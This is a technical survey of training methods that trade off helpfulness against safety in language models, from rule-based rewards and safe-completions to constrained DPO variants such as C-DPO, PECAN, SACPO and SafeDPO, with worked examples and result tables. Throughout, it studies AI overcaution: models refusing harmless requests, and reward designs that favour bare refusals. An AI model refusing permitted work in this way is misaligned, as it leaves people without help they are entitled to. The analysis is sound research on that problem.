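To correct their over-cautious model, Mu and colleagues wrote down the ranking they wanted and fit the reward to it. They first sorted requests by how the model should respond. It should comply with harmless requests, briefly refuse requests for criminal advice, and decline requests about self-harm with more sympathy. For each response, a separate language model then estimated the probability that simple statements were true, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental".

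The total reward is a sum:

helpfulness reward + w₁ · φ₁ + w₂ · φ₂ + …

Each φ is one of these probabilities, or the probability that the response belongs to a broader class such as "ideal" or "disallowed". The developers choose the weights by fitting them to pairs of responses whose correct order follows from the rules. For each pair, they minimise

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

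which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. If the helpfulness model gives harmful instructions 3 points and a refusal 0, the rules must favour the refusal by at least 4 points. The ranking therefore determines the weights, whereas in a plain weighted sum the weights determine the ranking.

The method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which the researchers used to tune the instructions for the checking model. They compared it with reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone and with the corrected version of their human safety data. Researchers on the team judged the results without knowing which model had written each response:

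| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the model trained on human data. The score weights both columns equally, so unsafe answers count no more than refusals of harmless requests. A developer who worries more about harm could reasonably prefer the model trained on human data. On a set of unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, 0.2% of its responses contained disallowed content, compared with 4% for the rule-trained model.

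Ranking responses correctly doesn't determine how strongly training should enforce that ranking. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, all multiplied by 10. On a smaller model, replacing the fitted weights with these raised the share of responses without disallowed content from 94.5% to 98.6%, but lowered the share of harmless requests the model answered from 93.7% to 87.7%.

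These rules also define the ideal response to a criminal request as a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. If the prompt in the four-response example were a criminal request, the refusal would rank above A, the safe answer that meets any legitimate need behind the question.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI's next approach, which it used to train GPT-5, changed that preference. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method and argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the request instead of the answer. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full calculations for igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused outright when a slightly blunter request asked for the same information.

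Safe-completion training scores only the final response. On safety-related prompts, the reward is

safety score × helpfulness score

with both scores between 0 and 1. A full violation of the content policy has a safety score of 0, a minor or borderline one falls in between, and a compliant response scores 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining why it won't and offering a useful alternative. Before reinforcement learning, the model also learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to something else.

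The product captures the idea that helpfulness counts only when a response is safe. In the four-response example, C and D would receive zero reward if both were clear violations, however detailed C was. A would receive more than B because both are safe and A is more helpful. Unlike BFPO, this reward doesn't rank C below D unless the safety scorer scores them differently.

The formula is less strict than the stated aim, which is to maximise helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints." A fully helpful response with a borderline safety score of 0.5 gets 0.5 overall, more than a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.4. A safe but useless refusal gets 0, the same as a severe violation. How strict the model is therefore depends on how harshly the safety scorer marks borderline answers and how much credit a good refusal gets for indirect help.

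Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests that could serve good or bad ends, slightly less safe on malicious requests, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious requests scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness, on a 4-point scale, than those of the refusal-trained model.

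The scoring scale partly explains that last gain, because it gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety advice or alternatives 2 or 3. The human evaluation is more persuasive. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found its response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses.

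GPT-5's unsafe responses tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the training method. But that experiment changed the training examples along with the reward, so it can't show how much the multiplication contributed.

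*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that similarly trains models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives. Its own method adjusts a model while it is running, without changing which requests the model answers or refuses.

### Choosing better safety data

A combined score can teach a model to recognise a harm only if the model has the relevant knowledge. Tan and colleagues distinguish prompts that mention something harmful without malicious intent, prompts that express malicious intent without mentioning anything obviously harmful, and prompts that do both. In their experiments, using more than about 3,000 examples of malicious intent made little difference, but performance on prompts that mentioned harmful things kept improving with more data. They attribute this improvement to gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, comparisons about insults won't teach a model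 to be careful with acetomorphine if it doesn't know that acetomorphine is heroin.

Equilibrate RLHF uses 10,000 examples of harmful facts, 3,000 of malicious intent and 1,000 of both. During training, it counts only the parts of a preferred response whose reward is above a baseline, and only the parts of a rejected response whose reward is at or below it. This is meant to stop the model from learning that everything in a preferred response is good.

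The table compares this method with ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B, using GPT-4's safety judgements. General ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Measure | DPO, 60,000 safety examples | Equilibrate RLHF, 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe on BeaverTails | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Safe on selected WildChat prompts | 95.2% | 93.5% |
| Safe on Bal-Safe | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| General ability | 59.8% | 67.9% |

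The smaller dataset clearly did less damage to general ability, which was 67.3% before training. The evidence for a safety advantage is weaker, because DPO was slightly safer on both public tests and the large gain was on Bal-Safe, a set of difficult prompts from the company's own search app that the researchers have not released. When they let a model look up information and check its own answer, its safety score on prompts about harmful things rose from 73% to 90%. This supports their view that many of the failures come from missing knowledge, which ranking responses cannot supply.

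### A ceiling set by the prompts

Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts also matter, because a prompt with only one intent restricts how well any response can do on both helpfulness and safety. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt from a model and scored them on both objectives. On prompts from a safety dataset, over 30% of responses had the lowest possible helpfulness score, and drawing more samples didn't improve the results.

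Training on the best and worst of these samples reached the same limit on helpfulness. When the researchers mixed the safety and helpfulness pairs, the model was harmless over 99% of the time, but its helpfulness win rate rose only from 50% before preference training to 53–54%, whether they drew 16 or 64 samples per prompt.

Their remedy, MORA, rewrites the prompts. It finds safety prompts on which the model's answers are unhelpful and uses a language model to merge each with a request that has a complementary purpose. The model then answers several versions of the merged prompt. Among the versions that draw both acceptable and unacceptable responses, MORA selects the one with the widest gap in reward between the two groups. That version's best acceptable response and worst unacceptable response form a DPO pair, with the acceptable one preferred. A bare refusal is no longer an easy way to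 produce the preferred response, because it leaves the legitimate part of the request unanswered.

Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these examples and trained Llama-3 on them together with UltraFeedback:

| Method | Harmless on AdvBench | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
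| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA did best on both helpfulness and safety, which suggests that some of the apparent conflict between them comes from training on separate kinds of prompt, but doesn't show that the conflict is gone. A merged prompt has a legitimate part that a model can answer well, which already makes a higher helpfulness score possible. A prompt that asks only for a methamphetamine recipe has no such part. The evaluation tested helpfulness with ordinary instructions and safety with plainly harmful ones, so it didn't measure how the model handles the mixed requests it was trained on, or how often it refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

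## Meeting a safety constraint with preference losses

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm and uses reinforcement learning to meet it. Several groups want to enforce the limit without reinforcement learning, because DPO takes less compute and is more stable than PPO with a changing λ.

The closed form gives the best policy for any fixed λ, so a developer who knew the right λ could use DPO to train toward that policy. But DPO needs labels that follow a single score, and annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately rather than ranking responses by r − λc. The methods below differ in how they combine these two judgements into one policy and in how they find λ.

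### C-DPO: relabelling the pairs

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, create the missing labels artificially. Their method, C-DPO, starts with a trained reward model, a trained cost model and a guess at λ, and then repeats three steps:

1. Score both responses in every pair and draw a new label at random, preferring y₁ with probability σ([r(x, y₁) − λc(x, y₁)] − [r(x, y₂) − λc(x, y₂)]).
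2. Train the policy on the new labels with DPO.
3. Sample responses from the trained policy and estimate their average cost. Raise λ if the average is above the limit, and lower it if the average is below.

In the four-response example, the harmful instructions (C) beat the safe, helpful answer (A) in 73% of helpfulness comparisons. With λ = 0.48, C's combined score is 0.44 lower than A's, so the new labels favor C 39% of the time. Raising λ to 1 reduces this to 12%.

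C-DPO removes PPO but still needs both score models and the comparisons and safety labels to train them. Each change in λ also requires another DPO run. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) add in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that the update doesn't stop λ from becoming negative. This could happen if the model were already safer than the limit requires. A negative λ would then reward harm until the average cost rose to the limit.

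Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO on Llama-2-7B with a limit of zero, using 2,000 BeaverTails prompts and five responses to each:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

At λ = 0.4, C-DPO meets the limit and has a much higher reward than Beaver-v1. But Beaver-v1 started from a different model and is much safer than the limit requires, so the table doesn't show which algorithm is better. The costs also vary widely around their averages, so if those at λ = 0.4 are spread roughly evenly around their average of −0.58, nearly half of the responses have a cost above zero.

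### PECAN: finding λ before training

Huang and colleagues want to train the final model only once. They call their approach constrained alignment via dualization, and PECAN is the version that uses preferences alone. It needs pairs with one label for helpfulness and another for safety, but no reward or cost model. The developer:

1. trains one model with DPO on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels
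2. samples responses from the reference model and records how probable each one is under all three models
3. calculates λ from these probabilities
4. relabels the pairs using the combined score and trains the final model on them with DPO

The two models from step 1 replace the score models. As in MODPO, the implied helpfulness score is β log(π_helpful/π_ref) and the implied safety score is β log(π_safe/π_ref). The combined score is the helpfulness score plus λ times the safety score.

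Step 3 works because the closed form gives the best policy for every λ as a reweighting of the reference model. A developer can therefore sample responses from the reference model, reweight them for a candidate λ and estimate the resulting policy's safety without training it. The tables for the four-response example came from the same kind of calculation. Huang and colleagues find the right λ by minimising a function that has an explicit formula and a single minimum.

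PECAN learns only from comparisons, so its limit is relative to the reference model. The new model's average safety score must exceed the reference model's by a margin b. Whatever comparisons can't determine about the scores cancels out of this difference. In the four-response example, the reference model's average cost is 0, so a margin of 1 is equivalent to a cost limit of −1 and gives λ ≈ 1.08. But the margin sets only how much safer the new model must become, so if the reference model is very harmful, the new model can meet a large margin and still be dangerous.

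The estimate of λ also depends on the sample. If the best policy favours responses that the reference model rarely gives, a few sampled responses largely determine the estimate, making it unreliable. Huang and colleagues checked the calculation for MoCAN, a related method that uses ready-made reward and cost models, with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The trained models' safety gains were close to those predicted. They didn't run this check for PECAN because it has no separate safety model to measure against.

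In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later trained PECAN models at several values of λ. Raising λ from 0.15 to 3.2 increased the share of harmless responses from 48% to 91%, but helpfulness fell from 5.35 to 0.61, on a scale where a model trained only for helpfulness scores 10. PECAN can therefore reach very different balances between safety and helpfulness.

### SACPO: one objective after the other

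SACPO, from Wachi and colleagues, avoids relabelling altogether. The method relies on the fact that the closed form splits into factors:

π_ref · exp((r − λc)/β) = π_ref · exp(r/β) · exp(−λc/β)

After rescaling, π_ref · exp(r/β) is the policy that training for helpfulness alone would produce. Call it π_helpful. The constrained solution is therefore

π_best(y|x) ∝ π_helpful(y|x) · exp(−λc(x, y)/β)

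This has the same form as the original closed form, with π_helpful as the reference model, −c as the reward and β/λ as the strength of the KL penalty. A developer can train for helpfulness with ordinary DPO, and then train the result on safety pairs with the loss

−log σ( (β/λ)[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_helpful(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_helpful(y⁻|x))] )

where y⁺ is the safer response. A larger λ weakens the pull towards the helpful model and lets safety count for more.

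The four-response example confirms this. Helpfulness training gives A 24%, the refusal (B) 3%, C 64% and the poor harmful advice (D) 9%. With λ = 0.48 and β = 1, safety training multiplies these probabilities by 1.62, 2.61, 0.38 and 0.62. After rescaling, A has 50%, B 11%, C 32% and D 7%. Solving both objectives together with a limit of zero gave the same policy.

SACPO needs no reward or cost model, and the helpfulness and safety data can come from different prompts. The data can also be in different formats, because developers can replace DPO in either stage with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Developers can test the model between stages, or start from a model someone else has already trained to be helpful. The order of the stages shouldn't matter, since multiplying by the two factors in either order gives the same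 result. All of this depends on the standard KL penalty, because the factors don't separate in the same way under other measures of distance.

Wachi and colleagues tested SACPO on the reproduction of Alpaca-7B used for Safe RLHF. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. Applying DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety produced models that were more helpful and safer than the Safe RLHF models. KTO worked well for helpfulness but much less well for safety, for reasons that remain unclear. Reversing the order of the two steps usually gave comparable models, with exceptions that the researchers could explain only tentatively.

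### P-SACPO: merging to find λ

SACPO's derivation assumes that the developer knows λ, but the algorithm has no step for finding it. Wachi and colleagues trained models with a wide range of β/λ values and compared them. They argue against adjusting λ during training, because measurements of a language model's safety are noisy and every adjustment requires more training.

P-SACPO reduces the computation needed for the search. The developer trains the helpful model, trains it again for safety with a deliberately high λ, and then takes a weighted average of the two models' parameters, with weight q on the safer model. The developer can then try new values of q without further training.

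The closed form shows why this might work. Combining the two policies' probabilities as a weighted product would give exactly the best policy when λ is replaced by qλ. In the four-response example, combining the unsafe helpful model with the overcautious λ = 3 model at q = 0.36 gives the policy for λ = 1.08, which chooses A 65% of the time. Averaging the two models' parameters only approximates this product, but in the experiments it worked better than averaging the parameters of one model trained only for helpfulness and another trained only for safety.

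Neither version of SACPO enforces the limit during training, so someone has to measure the finished models and choose one that meets it. Wachi and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and the excess harm, but both bounds contain a factor of about exp(2E/β), where E combines errors in the implied scores with the error in λ. With β = 0.1, an E of 0.1 multiplies each bound by about 7, and an E of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000.

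### Primal-dual DPO: updating λ from safety labels

In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) also begin by training a helpful model with DPO, but they add a way to adjust λ. Their method, primal-dual DPO, trains two models (the helpful model and the final policy), while Safe RLHF trains three.

To derive its loss, they solve the closed form for the cost:

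c(x, y) = (1/λ)[r(x, y) − β log(π_best(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] + a term that depends only on x

The helpful model supplies the reward, since r equals β log(π_helpful/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on x. Putting the resulting cost into the Bradley-Terry formula for safety comparisons gives a loss that contains only policies. This loss is identical to SACPO's safety loss for the same λ, because the reference model cancels between the two logarithms in the cost, leaving c = (β/λ) log(π_helpful/π_best) plus a term in x. Wei and colleagues nonetheless present their "rearranged" loss as different from SACPO's. They also object, fairly, that the SACPO algorithm requires knowing the best λ in advance, though the factoring behind the algorithm holds for any λ.

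The method differs mainly in how it updates λ. If several annotators label a response from the reference model as safe or unsafe, and the chance of an "unsafe" label is σ(c), the method can estimate the cost c from the share of such labels. For example, a share of 88% means a cost of about 2. To estimate the current policy's average cost, the method multiplies each response's cost by π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which corrects for how much more or less often the policy would give that response than the reference model. In the four-response example, the helpful model gives C 64% of the time instead of 25%, so each sampled C gets a weight of about 2.6. The method then raises or lowers λ in proportion to the estimated average, within a range that the developer sets.

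This update needs safety labels on reference responses but no cost model. Wei and colleagues first fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 and 4, then started it at 2 and updated it using only 1,024 labelled examples. The extra training took less than an hour and gave better results than the fixed values.

They also bound how far the result can fall short. After K rounds, the shortfall in reward (after the KL penalty) is at most on the order of

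λ₁ · C_max/√K + B + λ_min · C_max

and the average cost exceeds the limit by at most on the order of

(C_max/(ρ√K)) · ((λ₁ − 2ρ)²/λ₁ + λ₁) + B/ρ

C_max is the largest possible size of a cost, λ₁ is the initial Lagrange multiplier, and λ_min and 2ρ are the lowest and highest values allowed for the multiplier. The multiplier can't reach zero because the loss divides by it. Running more rounds shrinks the terms with √K but doesn't remove B, which combines the errors from learning preferences and estimating costs.

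These bounds are hard to use because B grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, which is enormous for a language model. B is also large when the training pairs rarely include responses like the new policy's. An online version reduces this second problem by collecting new comparisons during training and favouring responses that the data cover poorly. The bounds also apply to an equal mixture of the policies from all K rounds, not to the last policy alone. Still, they account for how errors carry through the whole procedure, which earlier results didn't. Wei and colleagues note that the guarantee for PECAN's approach assumes that the best policy also meets the limit according to the estimated safety scores, an assumption that developers can't easily verify.

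Another version doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. It limits the average probability that people would judge a response more harmful than one from the reference model. The reference model scores 50% by definition, so a limit of 30%, for instance, would require a clear improvement. Like PECAN's margin, this limit is relative to the reference model.

The four methods need different data and models:

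| Method | Data | Models besides the final policy and the reference | How it sets λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Response pairs, plus the data behind both score models | Reward model, cost model | Measures the cost of each trained policy |
| SACPO | Helpfulness data and safety data, on the same or different prompts | Helpful model | By trial, or by merging models (P-SACPO) |
| PECAN | Pairs with both helpfulness and safety labels | Helpful model, safe model | Calculates it from reference responses |
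| Primal-dual DPO | Helpfulness pairs, safety pairs, safety labels | Helpful model | Reweights labelled reference responses |

### Can later training erase earlier training?

SACPO and primal-dual DPO both train for helpfulness before safety, so the model may forget what it learned earlier. In theory, the KL penalty prevents this by tying the final policy to the helpful model on every prompt. But in practice, the safety stage trains only on safety data, and nothing directly checks how the model's behaviour changes on other prompts.

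In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on two objectives in turn, in both orders, using four datasets. Each stage used the previous stage's model as its reference. The helpfulness and safety runs kept β at 0.3 throughout, which makes them effectively SACPO with λ = 1. The researchers measured how often the trained model favoured the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall improvement.

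| Dataset | Order of training | Earlier objective, before → after later training | Later objective, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 59.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 95.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 59.8% |
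| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 83.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 87.9% |

The objection is partly right. On HH-RLHF, the dataset built for an early helpful and harmless assistant, safety training removed about two-thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training did not reduce harmlessness, but safety training again reduced helpfulness when it came second. On UltraFeedback, where similar answers score well on both objectives, training on the second objective also improved performance on the first.

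Some declines are not forgetting, because SACPO is supposed to give up some helpfulness where it conflicts with safety. In the four-response example, safety training should reverse the model's preference for C over A, which would count as a loss in this test. The final scores on the two safety datasets differ by less than 3 percentage points between training orders, roughly as the theory predicts. The loss on HH-RLHF is more worrying because its helpfulness and harmlessness data share fewer than 1% of their prompts, and much of the loss occurred on ordinary prompts that didn't call for a trade-off.

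Bhandari and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing the direction of each training update with the direction that would improve the earlier objective. The two were almost at right angles in every run, so later training wasn't directly undoing earlier training. They suspect gradual drift or the absence of the earlier data, but call their evidence suggestive because they took only a few measurements per run and updated only about 1% of the model's parameters. They also scored existing responses instead of generating new ones, so the results don't show how noticeable the losses would be to a user.

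Mixing some helpfulness data into the safety stage might reduce drift, but the loss would no longer match SACPO's derivation. C-DPO and PECAN instead avoid drift by training each final policy on the combined labels in a single stage.

### SafeDPO: a reward of minus infinity

All four methods limit the average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still give some harmful responses. Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, returns to the per-response constraint that was dropped in Safe RLHF. The aim is to find the most helpful policy that never gives an unsafe response.

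They begin by changing the reward. A safe response keeps its helpfulness reward r(x, y), and an unsafe one gets minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) = 0, the closed form becomes

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) for safe responses, and 0 for unsafe ones

with Z(x) now summed over safe responses only. This requires the reference model to have some minimum chance of answering each prompt safely. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a refusal is always available.

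To justify the infinite penalty, they first study a finite one. If every unsafe response loses C_pen points of reward, the best policy is unsafe with probability at most ε once

C_pen ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards and δ is the reference model's minimum chance of a safe response. In the four-response example, rewards range from 0 to 3 and δ is 50%, so a penalty of 7.6 is enough to keep unsafe responses below 1%. As the penalty grows, the best policy approaches the one above.

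The next step is to work out which labels this reward would produce. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there are three cases:

- **Both responses are safe.** Their rewards haven't changed, so the original helpfulness label still applies.
- **Only one is safe.** The gap between the rewards is infinite, so the safe response wins with probability 1. If the original label already favoured it, the pair stays the same. Otherwise, the two responses swap places.
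- **Both are unsafe.** The gap is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which has no value. Kim and colleagues drop these pairs, arguing that the best policy never gives either response.

The developer keeps every pair whose winner is safe, swaps the winner and loser when only the loser is safe, and discards the pair when both responses are unsafe. Training on the resulting pairs with ordinary DPO targets the constrained policy. The method needs helpfulness pairs with a safety label on each response, but no safety comparisons, reward model, cost model or λ. Like plain DPO, it keeps only the policy and the reference model in memory.

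### The swaps on four responses

SafeDPO's rules change the six possible pairs as follows:

| Pair | More helpful response usually wins | After SafeDPO's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 88% | A, 88% |
| A and C | C, 73% | A, always |
| A and D | A, 73% | A, always |
| B and C | C, 95% | B, always |
| B and D | D, 73% | B, always |
| C and D | C, 88% | Discarded |

The safe response always wins in the four mixed pairs, so the DPO loss on them falls toward its minimum as the probabilities of C and D go to zero. The loss on the pair of A and B, whose label is unchanged, is lowest when A is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as B. The optimum therefore gives A a probability of 88%, B 12%, and C and D zero.

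Unlike a graded cost, SafeDPO does not favor the refusal over A, because both are labeled safe. It also ignores how harmful an unsafe response is, so the comparison between C and D provides no training signal, and the method may discard a lot of data. In BeaverTails, 55% of the labels are unsafe, so 30% of pairs would contain two unsafe responses if the labels within a pair were independent. The true share is probably higher because some prompts are more likely to lead to unsafe responses.

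A simpler option is to delete every pair whose winner is unsafe. In theory, deletion has the same optimum as swapping, because a safe response wins every mixed pair that remains. But B beats C in only 5% of helpfulness comparisons, so deletion would remove 95% of these pairs, while swapping keeps them all. Kim and colleagues found that harmful responses were far more common after deletion than after swapping.

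### A safety margin

Swapping labels may suppress unsafe responses only slowly, so SafeDPO adds a margin Δ to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Their loss becomes

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] − Δ )

where y⁺ is the safe response. Pairs of safe responses keep the ordinary loss.

Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the optimum unchanged. At the optimum, the unsafe response has probability zero and the gap inside σ is infinite, so subtracting a finite Δ makes no difference. The margin does affect training, because the size of each step is proportional to σ(Δ − gap). Once the gap reaches 5, this factor is below 0.01 without a margin but still above 0.99 with Δ = 10, the value in the main experiments, so training continues to widen the gap long after ordinary DPO would have slowed.

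If Δ is too large, the factor stays close to 1 for every mixed pair, however well the policy already separates the two responses. This removes the weighting that stops DPO from degrading the language model. Helpfulness fell at Δ = 50, and Kim and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 10.

They also suggest that the same changes would give other preference losses the same guarantees. This seems too broad, because a squared loss such as IPO's has a finite target gap. It wouldn't drive the probability of unsafe responses to zero, and adding a margin would move its optimum.

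### A separate multiplier for every example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) meets strict constraints without preference pairs by using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on example texts. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro object to average limits because a model can make up for serious failures on hard prompts by doing better than necessary on easy ones.

One approach starts from a helpful but unsafe model and keeps the new model as close to it as possible on ordinary instructions. The probability of a fixed refusal must be above one threshold on every unsafe prompt and below another on every safe prompt. SafeDPO's constraint applies to every response, whereas a model can meet this refusal limit on an unsafe prompt and still have some chance of answering it harmfully.

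Each training example i gets its own multiplier λᵢ, so a stubborn prompt can have a high price while an easy one costs nothing. Let vᵢ be the amount by which example i breaks its limit, which is negative if the example meets the limit with room to spare. The policy minimises its main loss plus, on average,

α · max(0, vᵢ + λᵢ/(2α))²

where α is a fixed positive number. This is the augmented Lagrangian method. When an example is exactly at its limit, the penalty rises at a rate of λᵢ, just as an ordinary multiplier would require, and it becomes steeper as the violation grows. The extra curvature helps because neural networks lack the simple geometry that ordinary multipliers rely on. After every few training steps, λᵢ rises if example i still breaks its limit and falls towards zero if there is room to spare.

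In tests of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, limits on individual prompts reduced the worst violations and also kept the model closer to the helpful one:

| Method | Average constraint loss on the worst 5% of examples | Distance from the helpful model (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on every prompt | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Hounie and colleagues tried a stricter average limit on another task, ranking search results, and the largest violations remained. A larger fixed weight didn't remove them either. On the safety task, the model with individual limits refused all the unsafe test prompts and lost 5% on a benchmark of ordinary instructions, while the other methods lost 9% at the same refusal rate.

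They also compared their method with SafeDPO. With individual limits, 96% of responses were harmless, compared with 47% for SafeDPO at Δ = 10. But the SafeDPO figure has an uncertainty of 30 percentage points and is far below what Kim and colleagues report, so the gap may be due more to the setup than to the method.

Some prompts may be mislabelled or have limits that are too hard to meet, and enforcing those limits strictly could distort the whole model. Hounie and colleagues therefore let each example exceed its limit by an amount learned during training, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess. Lowering this penalty brought the model closer to the helpful one but reduced the share of harmless responses from 96% to as little as 60%. The developer again has to choose a weight, this time for the penalty.

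A drawback of this constraint is that it counts only refusals as safe behaviour on unsafe prompts, so in the four-response example it would push the model towards B and away from A. A developer could replace the refusal with a safe, useful answer to each prompt, but someone would have to write those answers.

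## Is a constraint more than a well-chosen weight?

Safe RLHF, C-DPO, PECAN and SACPO all end up training a policy on r − λc, a weighted sum of reward and cost. A sceptic can therefore argue that a constraint on average cost is only a roundabout way of choosing the weight. Defenders reply that choosing the weight is the hard part, and that people find it easier to say how much harm they will accept than how much helpfulness they would give up to avoid a unit of harm. Some make the stronger claim that changing the weight during training produces a better model than any fixed weight.

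The mathematics supports the view that a constraint is no more than a well-chosen weight, as long as the policy can be any distribution over responses. The claim that a constraint is something more rests on experiments, whose results have several possible explanations.

### Why an average limit corresponds to a weight

Let J(π) be a policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, C(π) its average cost, and b the limit on that cost. The constrained problem is to maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b. For any fixed weight λ, let π_λ be the policy that maximises J(π) − λC(π).

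Suppose that some λ puts π_λ exactly at the limit, so that C(π_λ) = b. Now take any other policy π that meets the limit. It can't beat π_λ on the weighted objective, so

J(π) − λC(π) ≤ J(π_λ) − λb

Moving the cost to the other side gives

J(π) ≤ J(π_λ) − λ(b − C(π)) ≤ J(π_λ)

because b − C(π) is zero or more. No policy within the limit has a higher J than π_λ, so π_λ solves the constrained problem.

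Such a λ exists if at least one policy has an average cost strictly below b, a mild condition called strict feasibility. The derivative of π_λ's average cost with respect to λ is minus the variance of the cost (averaged over prompts) divided by β, so the average cost never rises as λ increases. For very large λ, the policy gives almost only the least harmful response to each prompt, so under strict feasibility its average cost must eventually fall below b. Either the policy is already within the limit at λ = 0, and the constraint makes no difference, or its average cost crosses b at some value λ*. Huang and colleagues, who introduced PECAN, reach the same conclusion from general duality theory.

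The argument covers limits on an average, not the per-response constraint, which no finite weight can enforce.

### The dual function

Huang and colleagues also give an explicit formula for finding λ*. Written for a limit on cost, it is

D(λ) = β · average over prompts of log[ average over reference responses of exp((r − λ(c − b))/β) ]

The dual function is the highest value that J(π) − λ(C(π) − b) can reach for a given λ. It is never below the best constrained score. Its slope is b − C(π_λ), so as λ increases, the function falls while the policy is over the limit b and rises once the policy is under the limit. The function is lowest at λ*. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest value and the best constrained score, and it is zero here.

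In the four-response example, with β = 1 and a limit of zero, the values are:

| λ | D(λ) | Average cost of π_λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.48 | 1.79 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.05 | −0.91 |
| 2 | 3.31 | −1.48 |

At λ ≈ 0.48, the policy has an average reward of 2.035 and a KL divergence of 0.246. The difference, 1.789, matches the minimum of the dual function.

### MoCAN: computing the weight from stored samples

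MoCAN is the version of Huang and colleagues' method for developers who already have a reward model and a cost model. Like PECAN, it finds λ* before training. It stores the reward r and cost c of each response sampled from the reference model, weights each response by exp((r − λc)/β), and adjusts λ until the weighted average cost equals the limit.

Changing the limit or β requires repeating the search, but not the sampling. The final training run for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15 hours on one graphics processor.

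Huang and colleagues trained models at eight values of λ and compared each model's gain in average safety score with the gain they had calculated beforehand. Five of the eight are below.

| λ | Predicted gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

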